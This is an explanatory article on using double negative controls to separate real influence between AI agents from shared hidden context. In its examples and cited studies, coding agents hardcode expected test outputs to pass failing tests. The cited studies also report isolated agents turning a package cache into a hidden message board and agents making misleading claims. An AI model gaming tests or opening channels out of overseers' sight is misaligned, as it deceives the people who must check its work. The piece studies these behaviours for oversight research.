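# Double negative controls for measuring how AI agents affect one another when they share hidden context

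## Why agreement between AI agents is hard to interpret

The double negative control method is a statistical way to estimate how much one thing affects another when an unmeasured factor affects both. It uses two other variables, called negative controls, which reflect the unmeasured factor but are not part of the cause-and-effect relation being studied. In *Identification and Estimation of Causal Peer Effects Using Double Negative Controls*, Egami and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2021) developed the method for social networks, where researchers want to know how much a friend's actions change a person's behaviour. The same question arises for AI agents, which are programs built on large language models that use tools to carry out long tasks. Several agents often work on one project at the same time.

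Two coding agents might work in the same deployment. The first, stuck on a failing test, writes code that detects the test and returns the expected answer, leaving the bug in place. An hour later, the second does the same in another file. The second agent may have opened the first one's accepted work and copied it. Or both agents may have read an instruction, hidden from anyone reviewing the logs, that only the visible tests matter. If so, the second agent would have cheated even without seeing the first one's work.

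Agents in ordinary products can come to agree by either route. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes teams of coding agents that share tasks and message each other. Each teammate loads the same project instructions, tool servers and skills, according to the developer site alexop.dev. Researchers already study the copying route for reward hacking, which means gaming a test or score instead of doing the task. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) describes experiments in which agents see an accepted cheat, presented either as a teammate's submission or as their own earlier attempt. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) models a chain in which each agent passes its successful submissions to the next.

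The remedy depends on why the agents agree. Closing the shared record would have stopped the second agent from copying the first, but it does nothing if both agents followed a hidden line in their shared context. In that case, somebody has to find the line and delete it.

### Confounding, with numbers

The first agent is the peer agent, and the second is the focal agent, whose behaviour the peer may have changed. A is the peer's earlier behaviour (1 if it took the shortcut, 0 if not), and Y is the focal agent's later behaviour. The shared context, U, is everything unmeasured that affects both, such as a common prompt, tool, memory, task or training history.

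Statisticians define the effect of A on Y through potential outcomes. For each run, meaning one separate and complete episode of the group's work, Y(1) is what the focal agent would do if the peer took the shortcut, and Y(0) is what it would do if the peer did not. The peer effect is the average of Y(1) − Y(0). Only one of the two outcomes happens in any run, so the logs never contain the difference. An analyst has to compare runs in which the peer took the shortcut with runs in which it did not. If the two sets of runs also differ in something else that affects Y, the comparison is confounded and may misstate the peer effect.

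A causal diagram shows the same problem with arrows from causes to effects. The peer effect is the arrow A → Y. Shared context adds the path A ← U → Y, which makes the two behaviours associated even if neither agent influences the other. Adjusting for a variable means comparing only runs where it has the same value. Adjusting for U would block this path, but nobody recorded U.

In an invented example, the hidden line is present in half of 1,000 runs. Each agent has an 80% chance of cheating when the line is present and a 10% chance when it is absent, and neither agent affects the other. The expected counts are:

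| | Focal agent cheats | Focal agent does not |
|---|---|---|
| Peer cheats | 325 | 125 |
| Peer does not | 125 | 425 |

The focal agent cheats in 72% of the runs where the peer cheats and in 23% of the runs where the peer doesn't. The naive estimate of the peer effect adjusts only for what the analyst measured. Here the analyst measured nothing to adjust for, so the estimate is the raw difference of about 50 percentage points, even though the true peer effect is zero.

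A second deployment with no hidden line could produce the same expected table. In this one, the peer cheats in 45% of runs, and the focal agent imitates it, cheating 72% of the time after seeing a cheat and 23% of the time otherwise. The peer effect here really is about 50 points. More runs would not distinguish the two deployments. Timestamps would not either, because the peer also cheats first in the first deployment, though only because it reaches a failing test sooner.

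### Agents that agree without talking, and agents that talk

Real models can easily agree without influencing one another. In *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) grouped four separate calls to one model, with no communication between them, and asked each to decide whether to participate, with a target of one third participating. When their prompts contained one shared random identifier, 91% of the groups running GPT-6 Sol and 88% of those running Gemini 3.8 Flash were unanimous, compared with the 19% and 22% expected from independent choices. The choices varied with the identifier's numerical value, although it had no bearing on the task. Few people would think to log such a field as a possible confounder. At least for GPT-6 Sol, an identical prompt alone was not enough to produce this effect. Without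 any identifier, its groups were unanimous 39% of the time, close to the 33% expected from independent choices.

Interaction between agents matters too, but its effect is hard to measure even in a fully controlled experiment. Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026), in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, ran groups of eight copies of one model, giving each copy the same system prompt and a short private brief. They compared copies that talked for 30 rounds with copies that had the same briefs but never talked. On a personality questionnaire unrelated to the discussion, the talking copies' answers drifted further than the silent copies' by 0.917 and 0.912 points in two scenarios (summed over five traits, so roughly 0.18 points per trait). But copies that wrote alone for the same number of model calls also drifted further than the silent ones, by 0.688 and 0.713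 points. That leaves about 0.2 points for the effect of having a partner, with intervals that include zero. Comparing only the talking and silent copies would have made the whole difference of about 0.9 points look like an effect of interaction.

A published dispute concerns the same ambiguity. Ashery and colleagues had reported that language models rewarded for choosing the same word as a partner settle on shared conventions. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, objected that the models would behave the same way if they had learned the game in training. In that case, the shared context would be their training history. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) responds with experiments in which a committed minority of agents shifted the outcome. This seems the right kind of response,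 because the experimenters changed what the peers did and observed the effect.

### The same problem among people

Social scientists met this difficulty long before AI agents existed. *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects* (Manski, 1993) named it the reflection problem, which arises when a researcher tries to infer from a group's behaviour whether the group's average behaviour influences its members. A later lecture, *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life* (Manski, 2006), compares the researcher to someone who knows nothing about optics and watches a person and their mirror image move almost together. As far as this observer can tell, the image might drive the person, the person might drive the image, or an outside stimulus might move both.

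In the linear model of the working-paper version, *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects* (1991), a member's expected behaviour is β times the group's average behaviour plus γ times the member's own characteristics z. Averaging over the group gives a mean behaviour of γ/(1 − β) times the average of z. If everyone in a group has the same z, the data can reveal only that ratio, so no social influence (β = 0) with γ = 2 fits exactly as well as strong influence (β = 0.5) with γ = 1. Manski was writing about outcomes such as school dropout, but the condition also closely fits a fleet of agents with one common configuration per deployment. This is a favourable case, since the model assumes that no unmeasured factor separates one group from another.

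Manski's model uses only group averages, but Shalizi and Thomas (2010) showed in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* that knowing exactly who is connected to whom does not help. They ask whether Ian would jump off a bridge if his friend Joey did. Ian might jump because Joey inspired him, because they became friends through a shared taste for thrills, or because both are on the Tacoma Narrows Bridge as it collapses in November 1940.

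Their proof concerns the second answer. Joey's past behaviour is informative about Joey's hidden traits. Because the two are friends, Joey's traits are informative about Ian's, which help determine what Ian does next. So Joey's past predicts Ian's future whether or not Joey influences Ian. Adjusting for past behaviour does not remove this association, nor does adjusting for observed traits or assuming that every relationship is linear.

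Shalizi and Thomas also show that one person's past can predict another's behaviour better than the reverse even when neither influences the other. Suppose Ian names Joey as a friend, but Joey does not name Ian. If Joey's past predicts Ian's behaviour better than Ian's past predicts Joey's, an observer might conclude that Joey influences Ian. Shalizi and Thomas found the same asymmetry in a simulated network with no influence. It can appear when the people whom others name differ systematically in some trait from the people who name them, and the link between that trait and behaviour is not the same everywhere. Someone reading agent logs may infer influence in the same way when one agent could read another's files but not the reverse. The warning applies there too, because a lead agent and its workers usually have different instructions.

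### Who is connected, and what surrounds them

Ian's thrill-seeking and the collapsing bridge are different sources of bias. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) calls the first homophily, the tendency of people who are already alike to form ties. In its example, two students become friends because both have a recent injury, and the injuries also make both gain weight. The collapsing bridge is an example of environmental confounding, where connected people share surroundings that affect both of them. In a diagram, homophily bias runs through the tie, because the analyst looks only at connected pairs and that selection links their hidden traits. Environmental bias can arise without a tie, through the same A ← U → Y structure as in the coding example.

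Among agents that one operator deploys together, their shared environment is probably a larger problem than any tendency to choose similar partners. The operator decides which agents work together and gives them common instructions and tools, so the agents have little chance to choose. This is an inference from how such teams are built, and nobody appears to have measured the relative size of the two problems. The inference is weaker where software assigns similar jobs to connected agents, and it may not hold on open platforms. *Attraction, Not Adaptation* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) studied Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and attributed the similarity among agents within forums mainly to which agents joined and stayed.

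### From a warning to a correction

If adjustment cannot remove the bias, it may at least be possible to detect it. In *Detecting implausible social network effects in acne, height, and headaches*, Cohen-Cole and Fletcher (2008) applied the regression methods then standard in studies of social contagion to outcomes that friends can hardly pass on. Their data covered 4,300 to 5,400 American adolescents who had each named a friend. Adolescents whose friend had acne had 1.62 times the odds of having acne themselves, and those whose friend had headaches had 1.47 times the odds of headaches. Each extra unit of height in the friend was associated with an extra 0.18 of a unit in the adolescent.

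Cohen-Cole and Fletcher call all three results significant, but the 95% intervals for acne (0.91 to 2.89) and headaches (0.93 to 2.33) include 1, the value for no association. Their argument therefore rests mainly on height, where no association would be 0 and the interval runs from 0.15 to 0.26, even though nobody grows taller because a friend did. All three estimates shrank and lost significance once the analysis adjusted for the adolescents' environment, so shared surroundings are a likely cause of the associations.

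A negative control outcome, W, reflects the shared context but cannot be affected by the peer's behaviour. If the peer's behaviour still predicts W, the association is confounded. This does not show how large the bias is for the outcome of interest, because a hidden instruction might barely change W but have a large effect on cheating. Subtracting the peer's association with W from its association with cheating is legitimate only if the bias is equally large in both, which is roughly what an early proposal by Elwert and Christakis, noted by Shalizi and Thomas, had to assume.

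The second control, a negative control exposure Z, is used to estimate how strongly the shared context acts on Y relative to W. Z also reflects the shared context, but it cannot affect Y or W except through the peer behaviour under study. When the peer's behaviour is held fixed, any association Z still has with Y or W must therefore come from the shared context. In the simplest linear case, if Z's association with Y is three times its association with W in regressions that include the peer's behaviour, the shared context also acts three times as strongly on Y as on W. If the peer's behaviour has a coefficient of 0.50 for Y and 0.10 for W in the same regressions, the bias in the Y coefficient is 3 × 0.10 = 0.30, and the peer effect is 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20.

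Egami and Tchetgen Tchetgen proved a far more general version of this, which requires conditions beyond the two exclusions just given. They suggest that the headache data could supply both negative controls, with a student's own headaches as W and the friend's as Z. Data that could previously only reveal bias in an estimate would then help correct it.

### What an outside analyst can see

The method is meant for an outside analyst who has timestamps, messages, outputs and a record of which agent could read which, but no access to the agents' weights, activations, hidden prompts or training data. An operator's own staff could read the prompts and adjust for them, at least for the part of the shared context that is text.

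The record of which agents could read which others may be wrong. Eichhorn, Schirmer and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)* that in July 2026, agents in OpenAI evaluations that were supposed to be isolated from one another made a package cache into a message board, and roughly 1,200 of them used it. A map based on the system's design would have shown no connections between them.

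Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) reproduced something similar in a controlled experiment, reported in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*. They gave each of four agents a scratch store that the prompt presented as the agent's own workspace, and gave two of the agents one half each of a calculation. When the store was secretly shared, both of those agents reached the joint answer in 49 of 50 runs in one implementation and 47 of 50 in another, but they never did when the stores were private.

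Access is also poor evidence of influence. In one of their runs, two agents with unrelated sequence problems both saved a result under the name "eighth_term", because both tasks asked for an eighth term. One agent then opened the entry, found the other's 77, noted that it was wrong and submitted its own answer, 52. The log records that one agent read the other's result, but this happened because the tasks were worded similarly, and it did not change the answer.

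Sometimes agents agree both because one copied another and because they had the same instructions. When Abrahamsson and colleagues deleted an instruction in the common prompt to check the workspace again before submitting, reads across agents fell from 50 of 50 runs to 1 of 50 for GPT-6 Astra. In that experiment, the shared context determined whether any influence could happen at all. It is therefore more useful to ask how much the focal agent's behaviour would change if the peer's were different.

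Nobody seems to have used paired negative controls to study that question in AI agents. Two targeted searches of the preprint literature in December 2026 found no such study, but they did not cover the wider web, so unpublished or commercial uses may exist. The closest precedent is the work on human networks, and *Spatiotemporal Proximal Causal Inference under Hidden Confounding and Interference* (2026) credits Egami and Tchetgen Tchetgen with bringing the approach to peer effects in a single observed network. Their theorem applies to any variables that meet its conditions, whether or not they describe people. It is an empirical question whether logs from language-model agents contain two such variables, and the experiments on agents described above were not designed to answer it.

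## How a pair of negative controls removes hidden bias

Suppose an agent's behaviour comes as a score, such as how many corners it cuts in a run, measured from the average. The shared context has some value U in each run, and the logs contain four variables that depend on it:

- A = U + noise, the peer's earlier behaviour
- W = U + noise, the negative control outcome
- Z = U + noise, the negative control exposure
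- Y = 0.3A + U + noise, the focal agent's later behaviour

Each variable has its own noise. U and the four noise terms are independent of one another, with variance 1. The true peer effect is 0.3, meaning that raising the peer's score by one point raises the focal agent's by 0.3. An analyst wants to recover this effect and can use any number of runs, but never sees U.

The slope in a regression of Y on A alone is the covariance of A and Y (a measure of how much they rise and fall together) divided by the variance of A. The covariance is 1.6, of which 0.6 comes from the peer effect and 1 from the shared context. The variance is 2, so the naive estimate is 0.8.

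Adding W and Z to the regression as stand-ins for U lowers the coefficient of A to 0.55, which is still nearly twice the true value of 0.3. W and Z are noisy measurements of U, so runs with equal W and equal Z can still differ in U, and the coefficient of A still includes part of U's effect. Adding more controls of the same quality reduces the bias only slowly. With k controls the coefficient is 0.3 + 1/(k + 2), so reducing the bias to 0.01 would take 98 controls. Tchetgen Tchetgen, Ying and colleagues (2020), in *An Introduction to Proximal Causal Learning*, point out this remaining bias for linear models generally. Chen, Bhattacharya and Keith (2024), in *Proximal Causal Inference with Text Data*, prove a similar result for stand-ins that a language model infers from text.

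W can instead serve as a negative control. The peer cannot affect W, so the slope of W on A, which is 0.5, is entirely bias. If the shared context affects Y r times as strongly as it affects W, the peer effect is 0.8 − 0.5r. The correct value, 0.3, follows from r = 1, but the analyst doesn't know r. If r were 1.6, the peer effect would be zero, and if r were 2.6, it would be −0.5. If all the variables are normally distributed, one can choose the other strengths in the example so that each of these three values of r fits the joint distribution of A, W and Y exactly. *A Confounding Bridge Approach for Double Negative Control Inference on Causal Effects* (Miao and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2018) uses a model of this kind to show that a single control may not reveal even the sign of an effect.

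Z supplies the second equation needed to find the effect. The analyst chooses a and w so that the remainder, Y − aA − wW, is uncorrelated with both A and Z. Matching covariances with A gives 2a + w = 1.6, and matching covariances with Z gives a + w = 1.3. The solution is w = 1 and a = 0.3, the true effect. This works because the remainder is then the noise in Y minus the noise in W, and both are unrelated to A and Z.

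The bridge function in this example, 0.3A + W, predicts Y poorly. Its error variance is 2, against 1.33 for an ordinary regression of Y on A and W, which gives about 0.63A + 0.33W. The regression predicts better because it puts less weight on the noisy W and compensates with more weight on A, and this extra weight on A biases the estimate of A's effect. The bridge function keeps the full weight on W, whose noise averages out across runs with the same shared context.

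### What the theorem assumes

Egami and Tchetgen Tchetgen prove the general result without assuming linearity. Their first theorem concerns pairs of connected units, here a peer agent and a focal agent. All of its conditions apply among connected pairs with the same measured characteristics, which the formulas below omit. The symbol ⟂ means "is independent of", and a vertical bar means "given", so "| U" means "among runs with the same shared context".

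Ignorability given U is the condition Y(a) ⟂ A | U. It means that among runs with the same shared context, what the peer actually did is unrelated to what the focal agent would do under any given peer behaviour. This is easy to accept because U can include anything, even whatever traits led the two agents to be connected. But the more U includes, the harder it is for W and Z to reflect it, which makes the later conditions harder to satisfy.

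Three independence conditions define the controls:

- W ⟂ A | U
- Z ⟂ Y | A, U
- Z ⟂ W | A, U

These conditions require more than that the peer cannot affect W and that Z cannot affect Y or W. They also rule out any common cause that U leaves out. If a flaky server disturbs both A and W and is not part of U, the condition on W fails even though neither variable affects the other. The conditions still allow W to affect Y and Z to affect A.

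Olivas-Martinez, Gilbert and Rotnitzky (2025) present a vaccine study with all of these parts in *Proximal Causal Inference for Modified Treatment Policies*. They ask how the level of antibodies that neutralize the COVID-19 virus (A) affects later infection (Y), when nobody can measure a person's general immune capacity (U). Their W is the burden of respiratory symptoms for which the patient tested negative for the virus, since antibodies to this virus should not prevent other infections. Their Z is the level of antibodies that bind to the virus's spike protein. In their immunological model, binding protects only through neutralization, so Z can affect Y only through A.

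The next assumption is that a bridge function exists, meaning some function h with

E(Y | A = a, U) = E{h(W, a) | A = a, U} for every a.

E(Y | A = a, U) is the average of Y among runs with that peer behaviour and that shared context. On average, h(W, a) must vary with the shared context exactly as the focal agent's outcome does. The function can take any form. For example, suppose the shared context multiplies the outcome, so that the average of Y is exp(0.3A + U), and W is U plus normal noise of variance 1. The bridge function is then exp(0.3A + W − ½), where subtracting ½ corrects for the noise raising the average of exp(W). Egami and Tchetgen Tchetgen prove that a bridge function exists when W is informative enough about U and some technical conditions hold. Nobody can confirm from the logs that one exists, because the equation contains U, which is hidden.

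The relevance condition on Z, which statisticians call completeness, requires that if a function f satisfies E{f(W) | Z = z, A = a} = 0 for almost every z, then f(W) is itself zero. In other words, every feature of W that varies must have an average that shifts with Z when the peer's behaviour is held fixed. The linear example needs a much weaker condition, that the average of W changes with Z at a fixed A.

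The argument also needs overlap, which is not among the numbered assumptions in Egami and Tchetgen Tchetgen's theorem. *Efficient estimation of average treatment effects with unmeasured confounding and proxies* (2025) states that, for a treatment with two values, the probability of each value given U must stay away from 0 and 1. If a hidden line in the prompt made the peer cheat every time, no run would show what the focal agent does when the line is present and the peer does not cheat. Data cannot test this condition, again because U is unobserved, as Olivas-Martinez and colleagues note for their own version of it.

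### Why averaging the bridge function gives the peer effect

The proof has two parts. One shows that the observed data determine h, and the other shows that averaging h gives the peer effect.

Take all runs with particular values of Z and A. They contain a mixture of shared contexts. Once A and U are fixed, Z makes no difference to Y, so the average of Y in these runs depends only on the mixture:

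E(Y | Z, A) = E{ E(Y | A, U) | Z, A }.

Z makes no difference to W either once A and U are fixed, so the same reasoning applies to h:

E{h(W, A) | Z, A} = E{ E(h(W, A) | A, U) | Z, A }.

By the definition of the bridge function, the inner averages on the right-hand sides are equal in every shared context. They remain equal after averaging over the same mixture, and therefore

E(Y | Z, A) = E{h(W, A) | Z, A}.

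This equation no longer contains U, and everything in it except h can be computed from logs. In the linear example, given Z and A, the average of Y is 0.3A + (A + Z)/3 and the average of W is (A + Z)/3, so h = 0.3A + W satisfies the equation.

Relevance guarantees that no other function satisfies the equation. If h and h′ both satisfied it, their difference would average to zero at every value of Z, and relevance implies that any such difference is zero.

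For the other part, fix a peer behaviour a. The average outcome if the peer behaved that way in every run is

E{Y(a)} = E{ E(Y | A = a, U) } = E{ E(h(W, a) | A = a, U) } = E{ E(h(W, a) | U) } = E{h(W, a)}.

The outer averages are over the shared contexts of all runs. The first equality follows from ignorability and the second from the bridge function. The third holds because W is independent of A given U, and the last is ordinary averaging. The peer effect of changing the peer's behaviour from a′ to a is therefore the average of h(W, a) − h(W, a′) over all runs.

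The average has to cover all runs. Averaging h(W, 1) over only the runs in which the peer cheated would return the focal agent's raw cheating rate in those runs, where the hidden line is unusually common. Averaging over every run replaces that mix of contexts with the overall mix. The analyst never learns which runs had the line or how often it appeared.

In earlier work, *Measurement bias and effect restoration in causal inference* (Kuroki and Pearl, 2014) derived conditions under which proxies of an unmeasured confounder U are enough to recover a causal effect. Except in the special case of normal distributions, this approach first recovers how the proxy W depends on U. *Identifying Causal Effects With Proxy Variables of an Unmeasured Confounder* (Miao, Geng and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2016) showed that this step is unnecessary. The unknown distributions of W given U and of U enter the final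 formula only as a product, and that product is the distribution of W, which can be estimated directly from the data. The result therefore covers cases in which the relation between W and U is impossible to recover. Miao and Tchetgen Tchetgen then built the argument around the bridge function, and Egami and Tchetgen Tchetgen adapted their proof to peer effects.

### From pairs to networks

The theorem for pairs suits data from many separate runs, each with one peer and one focal agent. The second theorem covers a single network in which each agent may have several peers. Here A is a summary of all of an agent's peers' earlier behaviour that the analyst chooses, such as the share of peers that took the shortcut. Each agent i has its own U, W and Z, and Z may include several variables. The same four assumptions are otherwise stated for every agent, and the peer effect becomes an average over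 the agents in the network.

The same proof steps as before apply to each agent, but one bridge function has to work for every agent. If a lead agent and its workers respond differently to the same hidden instruction, the measured characteristics probably have to include the agent's role. The theorem allows influence from agents two or more steps away, and the analyst can adjust for their behaviour. Egami and Tchetgen Tchetgen describe networks whose ties are mutual, but their identification proof doesn't use this, so it should also hold where one agent can read another's files but not the reverse. A network does make it harder to judge the uncertainty of the estimate, because the agents' data are no longer independent.

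### The closed form for yes-or-no behaviour

When A and Z each take two values and the bridge function is linear without an interaction, the solution fits on one line:

peer effect = (difference in Y by A) − (difference in W by A) × (difference in Y by Z) / (difference in W by Z).

Differences by A are averaged over comparisons of runs with the same Z, and differences by Z over comparisons of runs with the same A. As in the linear correction described earlier, the corrected estimate is the naive estimate, adjusted for Z, minus the estimated bias in W times a scaling ratio.

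Take the invented deployment from earlier, where a hidden line in half the runs raised each agent's cheating rate from 10% to 80% and neither agent affected the other. Now let W record whether the focal agent skipped the documentation for its first file, before the peer did anything relevant. It does so in 60% of runs with the line and 20% without. Let Z record whether the peer skipped its own documentation in a file the focal agent cannot read, with rates of 70% and 30%. Given the hidden line, all four behaviours are independent. The expected rates are:

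| | Focal agent cheats (Y) | Focal agent skipped documentation (W) |
|---|---|---|
| Peer cheats, Z = 1 | 76.4% | 58.0% |
| Peer cheats, Z = 0 | 64.2% | 51.0% |
| Peer does not cheat, Z = 1 | 33.9% | 33.7% |
| Peer does not cheat, Z = 0 | 16.1% | 23.5% |

With Z held fixed, the peer's cheating (A) is associated with an average difference of 45.3 points in Y and 25.9 points in W. With A held fixed, Z is associated with an average difference of 15.3 points in Y and 8.75 points in W, a ratio of 1.75. The estimated peer effect is 45.3 − 25.9 × 1.75, which is zero to within rounding.

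Plotting the rate of Y against the rate of W for the four rows shows why. All four points fall on one straight line with slope 1.75. If the peer's cheating had raised the focal agent's cheating by 10 percentage points in every context, the two points for "peer cheats" would lie on a parallel line 10 percentage points higher. The slope is the scaling ratio, and the vertical gap between the lines is the peer effect. The line is the bridge function, h = −0.25 + 1.75W. Its two values, −0.25 and 1.5, are impossible as probabilities, but only the averages of h have to be valid rates. W occurs in 40% of all runs, so h averages 0.45, the focal agent's overall cheating rate.

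The second invented deployment had real imitation and no hidden line, so W would not differ with the peer's behaviour. The estimated bias would be zero, and the naive estimate of 50 points would need no correction. But Z would not predict W either, so the ratio would be zero divided by zero. One cannot tell from such logs whether a deployment has no hidden context or has hidden context that the controls fail to detect.

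Miao and Tchetgen Tchetgen apply the closed form to published figures on smoking in pregnancy. Babies of mothers who smoked weighed 150 g less. The negative controls are the child's body mass index at age seven (W) and the father's smoking (Z). The mother's smoking was associated with an index 0.15 higher, and the father's with a birthweight 10 g lower and an index 0.11 higher. The ratio is −10/0.11, or about −91, and the corrected effect is −150 + 91 × 0.15, or about −136 g. The choice of W is debatable, since smoking in pregnancy may affect a child's later weight. They calculate that smoking would have to lower the index by at least 1.5 to explain away the whole effect on birthweight, which they consider unlikely.

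### Difference-in-differences assumes the ratio

Difference-in-differences is a common way to estimate an effect from observations before and after an event. Applied to agents, it would compare how much the focal agent's behaviour changed in runs where the peer cheated with how much it changed in the other runs. This is the same as using the focal agent's earlier behaviour as W and subtracting W's association with A from Y's association with A. Egami and Tchetgen Tchetgen show that this estimate is the closed form with the ratio set to one. The usual "parallel trends" assumption is that the two sets of runs would have changed equally without the peer's influence, which here means that the shared context biases the earlier and later behaviour by the same amount.

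This is true in the linear example, where 0.8 − 0.5 gives the correct 0.3. Suppose instead that the shared context acts twice as strongly on Y, so that Y = 0.3A + 2U + noise. The naive slope becomes 1.3, and difference-in-differences gives 0.8. The pair of controls yields the equations 2a + w = 2.6 and a + w = 2.3, so a is still 0.3, and w is now 2. Agents could easily produce this pattern. For example, an instruction that only the visible tests matter may have little effect until a test fails, and a large effect after that.

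### How many values W must take

With categorical variables, W generally needs at least as many levels as U. This is because, for a given peer behaviour, the bridge function has one free number per level of W and must satisfy one equation per level of U.

Suppose there are three contexts: no hidden line, a line about visible tests, and a line about a deadline. A yes-or-no W is "yes" in 20%, 60% and 40% of runs, and the focal agent cheats in 10%, 80% and 80%. The average of any function of a two-valued W is a straight-line function of how often W is "yes". The straight line that fits the first two contexts gives 45% cheating in the deadline context, but the true figure is 80%, so no bridge function exists. A W with three levels would give the function the third free number it needs, provided that W's distribution in each context is not a weighted combination of its distributions in the others.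 This is a serious restriction for an outside analyst, who does not know how many distinct contexts the logs contain.

Relevance requires Z to have at least as many levels as W. If W has more levels than U, several bridge functions fit the data equally well and relevance, as defined above, fails. The effect is still recoverable. Miao and colleagues show that all of these bridge functions give the same answer if Z is informative enough about U itself, and Egami and Tchetgen Tchetgen prove a version of this for networks. Merging some levels of W and Z also works.

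If Z has too few levels to recover the effect, it may still be possible to test whether one exists. Without a peer effect, one function of W has to fit every combination of A and Z, just as one line fitted all four points in the table. Miao and colleagues turn this into a formal test, which requires W to have as many levels as U, and more combinations of A and Z than levels of W. Two-valued A and Z give four combinations, just enough for a three-level W.

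### Why Z is not an instrument

Economists often handle unmeasured confounding with an instrumental variable, which shifts A, affects Y only through A, and is unrelated to U. A coin flip that decides whether the peer gets a hard task could serve as one. A negative control exposure like Z is normally chosen because it reflects the shared context U, which disqualifies it as an instrument. The two are easy to confuse because Z also affects Y only through A, if at all. In the linear example, using Z as an instrument means dividing its covariance with Y by its covariance with A. This gives 1.3, which is even further from 0.3 than the naive estimate.

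The two methods are also easy to confuse because they can use the same software routine. Analysts usually compute instrumental-variable estimates by two-stage least squares, and Egami and Tchetgen Tchetgen recommend it for a linear bridge function too, but with W entered as the treatment, Z as the instrument, and A as an ordinary covariate. The program first regresses W on A and Z, which in the example gives the fitted value (A + Z)/3. It then regresses Y on A and that fitted value, which gives coefficients of 0.3 on A and 1 on the fitted value. An analyst who enters A as the treatment and Z as its instrument, out of habit, gets 1.3 instead of 0.3 from the same data. Egami and Tchetgen Tchetgen stress that they use the routine only for convenient computation and do not adopt the assumptions of instrumental-variable analysis.

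A valid instrument would still work as Z. Suppose Z is a random assignment unrelated to U, with variance 1, and A = Z + U + noise. Among runs with the same A, a higher Z then implies a lower U on average, so Z carries information about the shared context once A is fixed. The two equations become 3a + w = 1.9 and a = 0.3. Miao and Tchetgen Tchetgen prove that, when the outcome is linear in A and U, the estimate from a valid instrument remains correct even if the analyst chooses the wrong form for the bridge function.

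## Defining the effect of one agent on another

In the coding example, the effect of the peer taking the shortcut depends on the alternative it is compared with. "The peer did not take the shortcut" is vague, because it could mean that the peer reported the broken test, that it said nothing, or that there was no peer at all.

Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026), in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, compared the effect of a teammate's admission of cheating with two alternatives, silence and an honest message. They gave three agents coding tasks in which one test contradicted the instructions, and added a scripted fourth teammate. The agents cheated 66.2% of the time when this teammate posted that it had hardcoded the expected value, 62.9% when it stayed silent, and 55.7% when it posted that it had left the test failing and explained why. The admission therefore raised cheating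 by 3.3 percentage points compared with silence, but by 10.5 points compared with the honest message. An analyst who codes both alternatives as A = 0 would estimate an effect between these two, depending on how common each alternative is in the logs.

The silent teammate still appears in the team list, so comparing a message with silence separates the effect of the message from the effect of a peer's presence. Presence can also affect behavior, although the evidence here concerns users rather than peer agents. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) had agents negotiate with or without a simulated user to consult. When the user sent only stock replies such as "I'll leave it to you", the agents got no better payouts than without a user, but they misbehaved more, for example by making misleading claims.

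The same information can also have a different effect when it comes from a peer. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) had models answer a question a second time after reading other answers, presented either as plain repeated text or as the views of six named people. Attaching the names lowered the rated quality of the new answers by 0.07 to 0.15 points on a five-point scale. The difference is small, but it means that a note in shared memory and a signed message with the same words are slightly different treatments.

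Guerra and colleagues also found that models rated the same answer differently depending on whether they could see the peers' statements. Mistral-7B gave higher ratings when the peers were right and lower ones when they were wrong, while GPT-4o did the reverse. If a model measures the outcome by labelling the focal agent's behaviour, the analyst should hide the peer's messages from that model. Otherwise those messages can change the label without changing the behaviour.

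### The effect of being asked again

A message from a peer often gives the focal agent another turn, and models change their answers when asked again, even without any attempt to influence them. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, measured these changes in eight open models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. In each test, the chat history shows the model stating its confidence in a claim such as "Octopuses have three hearts". The next message reports another participant's estimate and asks for an updated figure. The control condition replaces the other participant's estimate with the sentence "Please reconsider your estimate". Dhayalkar ran the control 315 times per model, across 45 claims and seven starting confidence levels.

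Classical theories of consensus assume that an agent moves to a point between its own view and its peer's. Llama-3.1-8B landed outside that range in 41.4% of its updates, but in only 3.7% once Dhayalkar allowed for the drift seen in the control condition. Without that correction, the updates look like a strange reaction to peers. For the smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, the correction lowered the figure only from 68.3% to 38.0%, so drift does not explain all of its updates outside the range.

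Ignoring drift can reverse the apparent direction of influence. Suppose a model starts at 50% and would drop to 30% if merely asked to reconsider. If it instead reads a peer's estimate of 80% and answers 40%, the peer has raised its answer by 10 points, although the model seems to have moved away from the peer. Dhayalkar reports "active repulsion" in all eight models, but measures it from the model's starting confidence, so some of it may be drift.

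Drift is also large in a stronger model. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, took multiple-choice questions on which five copies of GPT-4o had disagreed and asked each copy to answer again. With no information about the others, the copies changed 37.0% of their answers. They changed 46.9% when they saw one another's answers, and 50.6% when they also saw the reasoning. Someone reading only the logs of the full discussion would see about half the answers change, but the peers' contributions added only about 14 percentage points.

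The control may overstate the drift that an ordinary extra turn produces, because it included an explicit instruction to reconsider and Dhayalkar's peer messages did not. On another benchmark, Hao and colleagues found that 16.7% of answers changed after such an instruction, compared with 8.8% after a neutral instruction to answer again.

In logs, the effect of the extra turn cancels out if the focal agent gets the same number of turns whatever the peer does. If a message from the peer triggers the turn, the effect remains, and negative controls will not remove it because the peer caused it. An analyst who wants only the effect of the message's content can compare shortcut messages with other messages sent at the same point. The negative controls must then meet their conditions among the runs that contain a message.

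### Reducing many peers to one number

If each of ten peers either cheats or does not, there are 1,024 possible combinations, and most will be too rare to compare. The analyst therefore has to summarize the peers' behavior in a single variable A, such as the share that cheated. Statisticians call the rule for this summary an exposure mapping. *Average versus expected causal effects under interference* (Karwa, Airoldi and Rubin, 2026) has other examples, including the number of peers that acted, whether any of them did, and a sum that gives some peers more weight.

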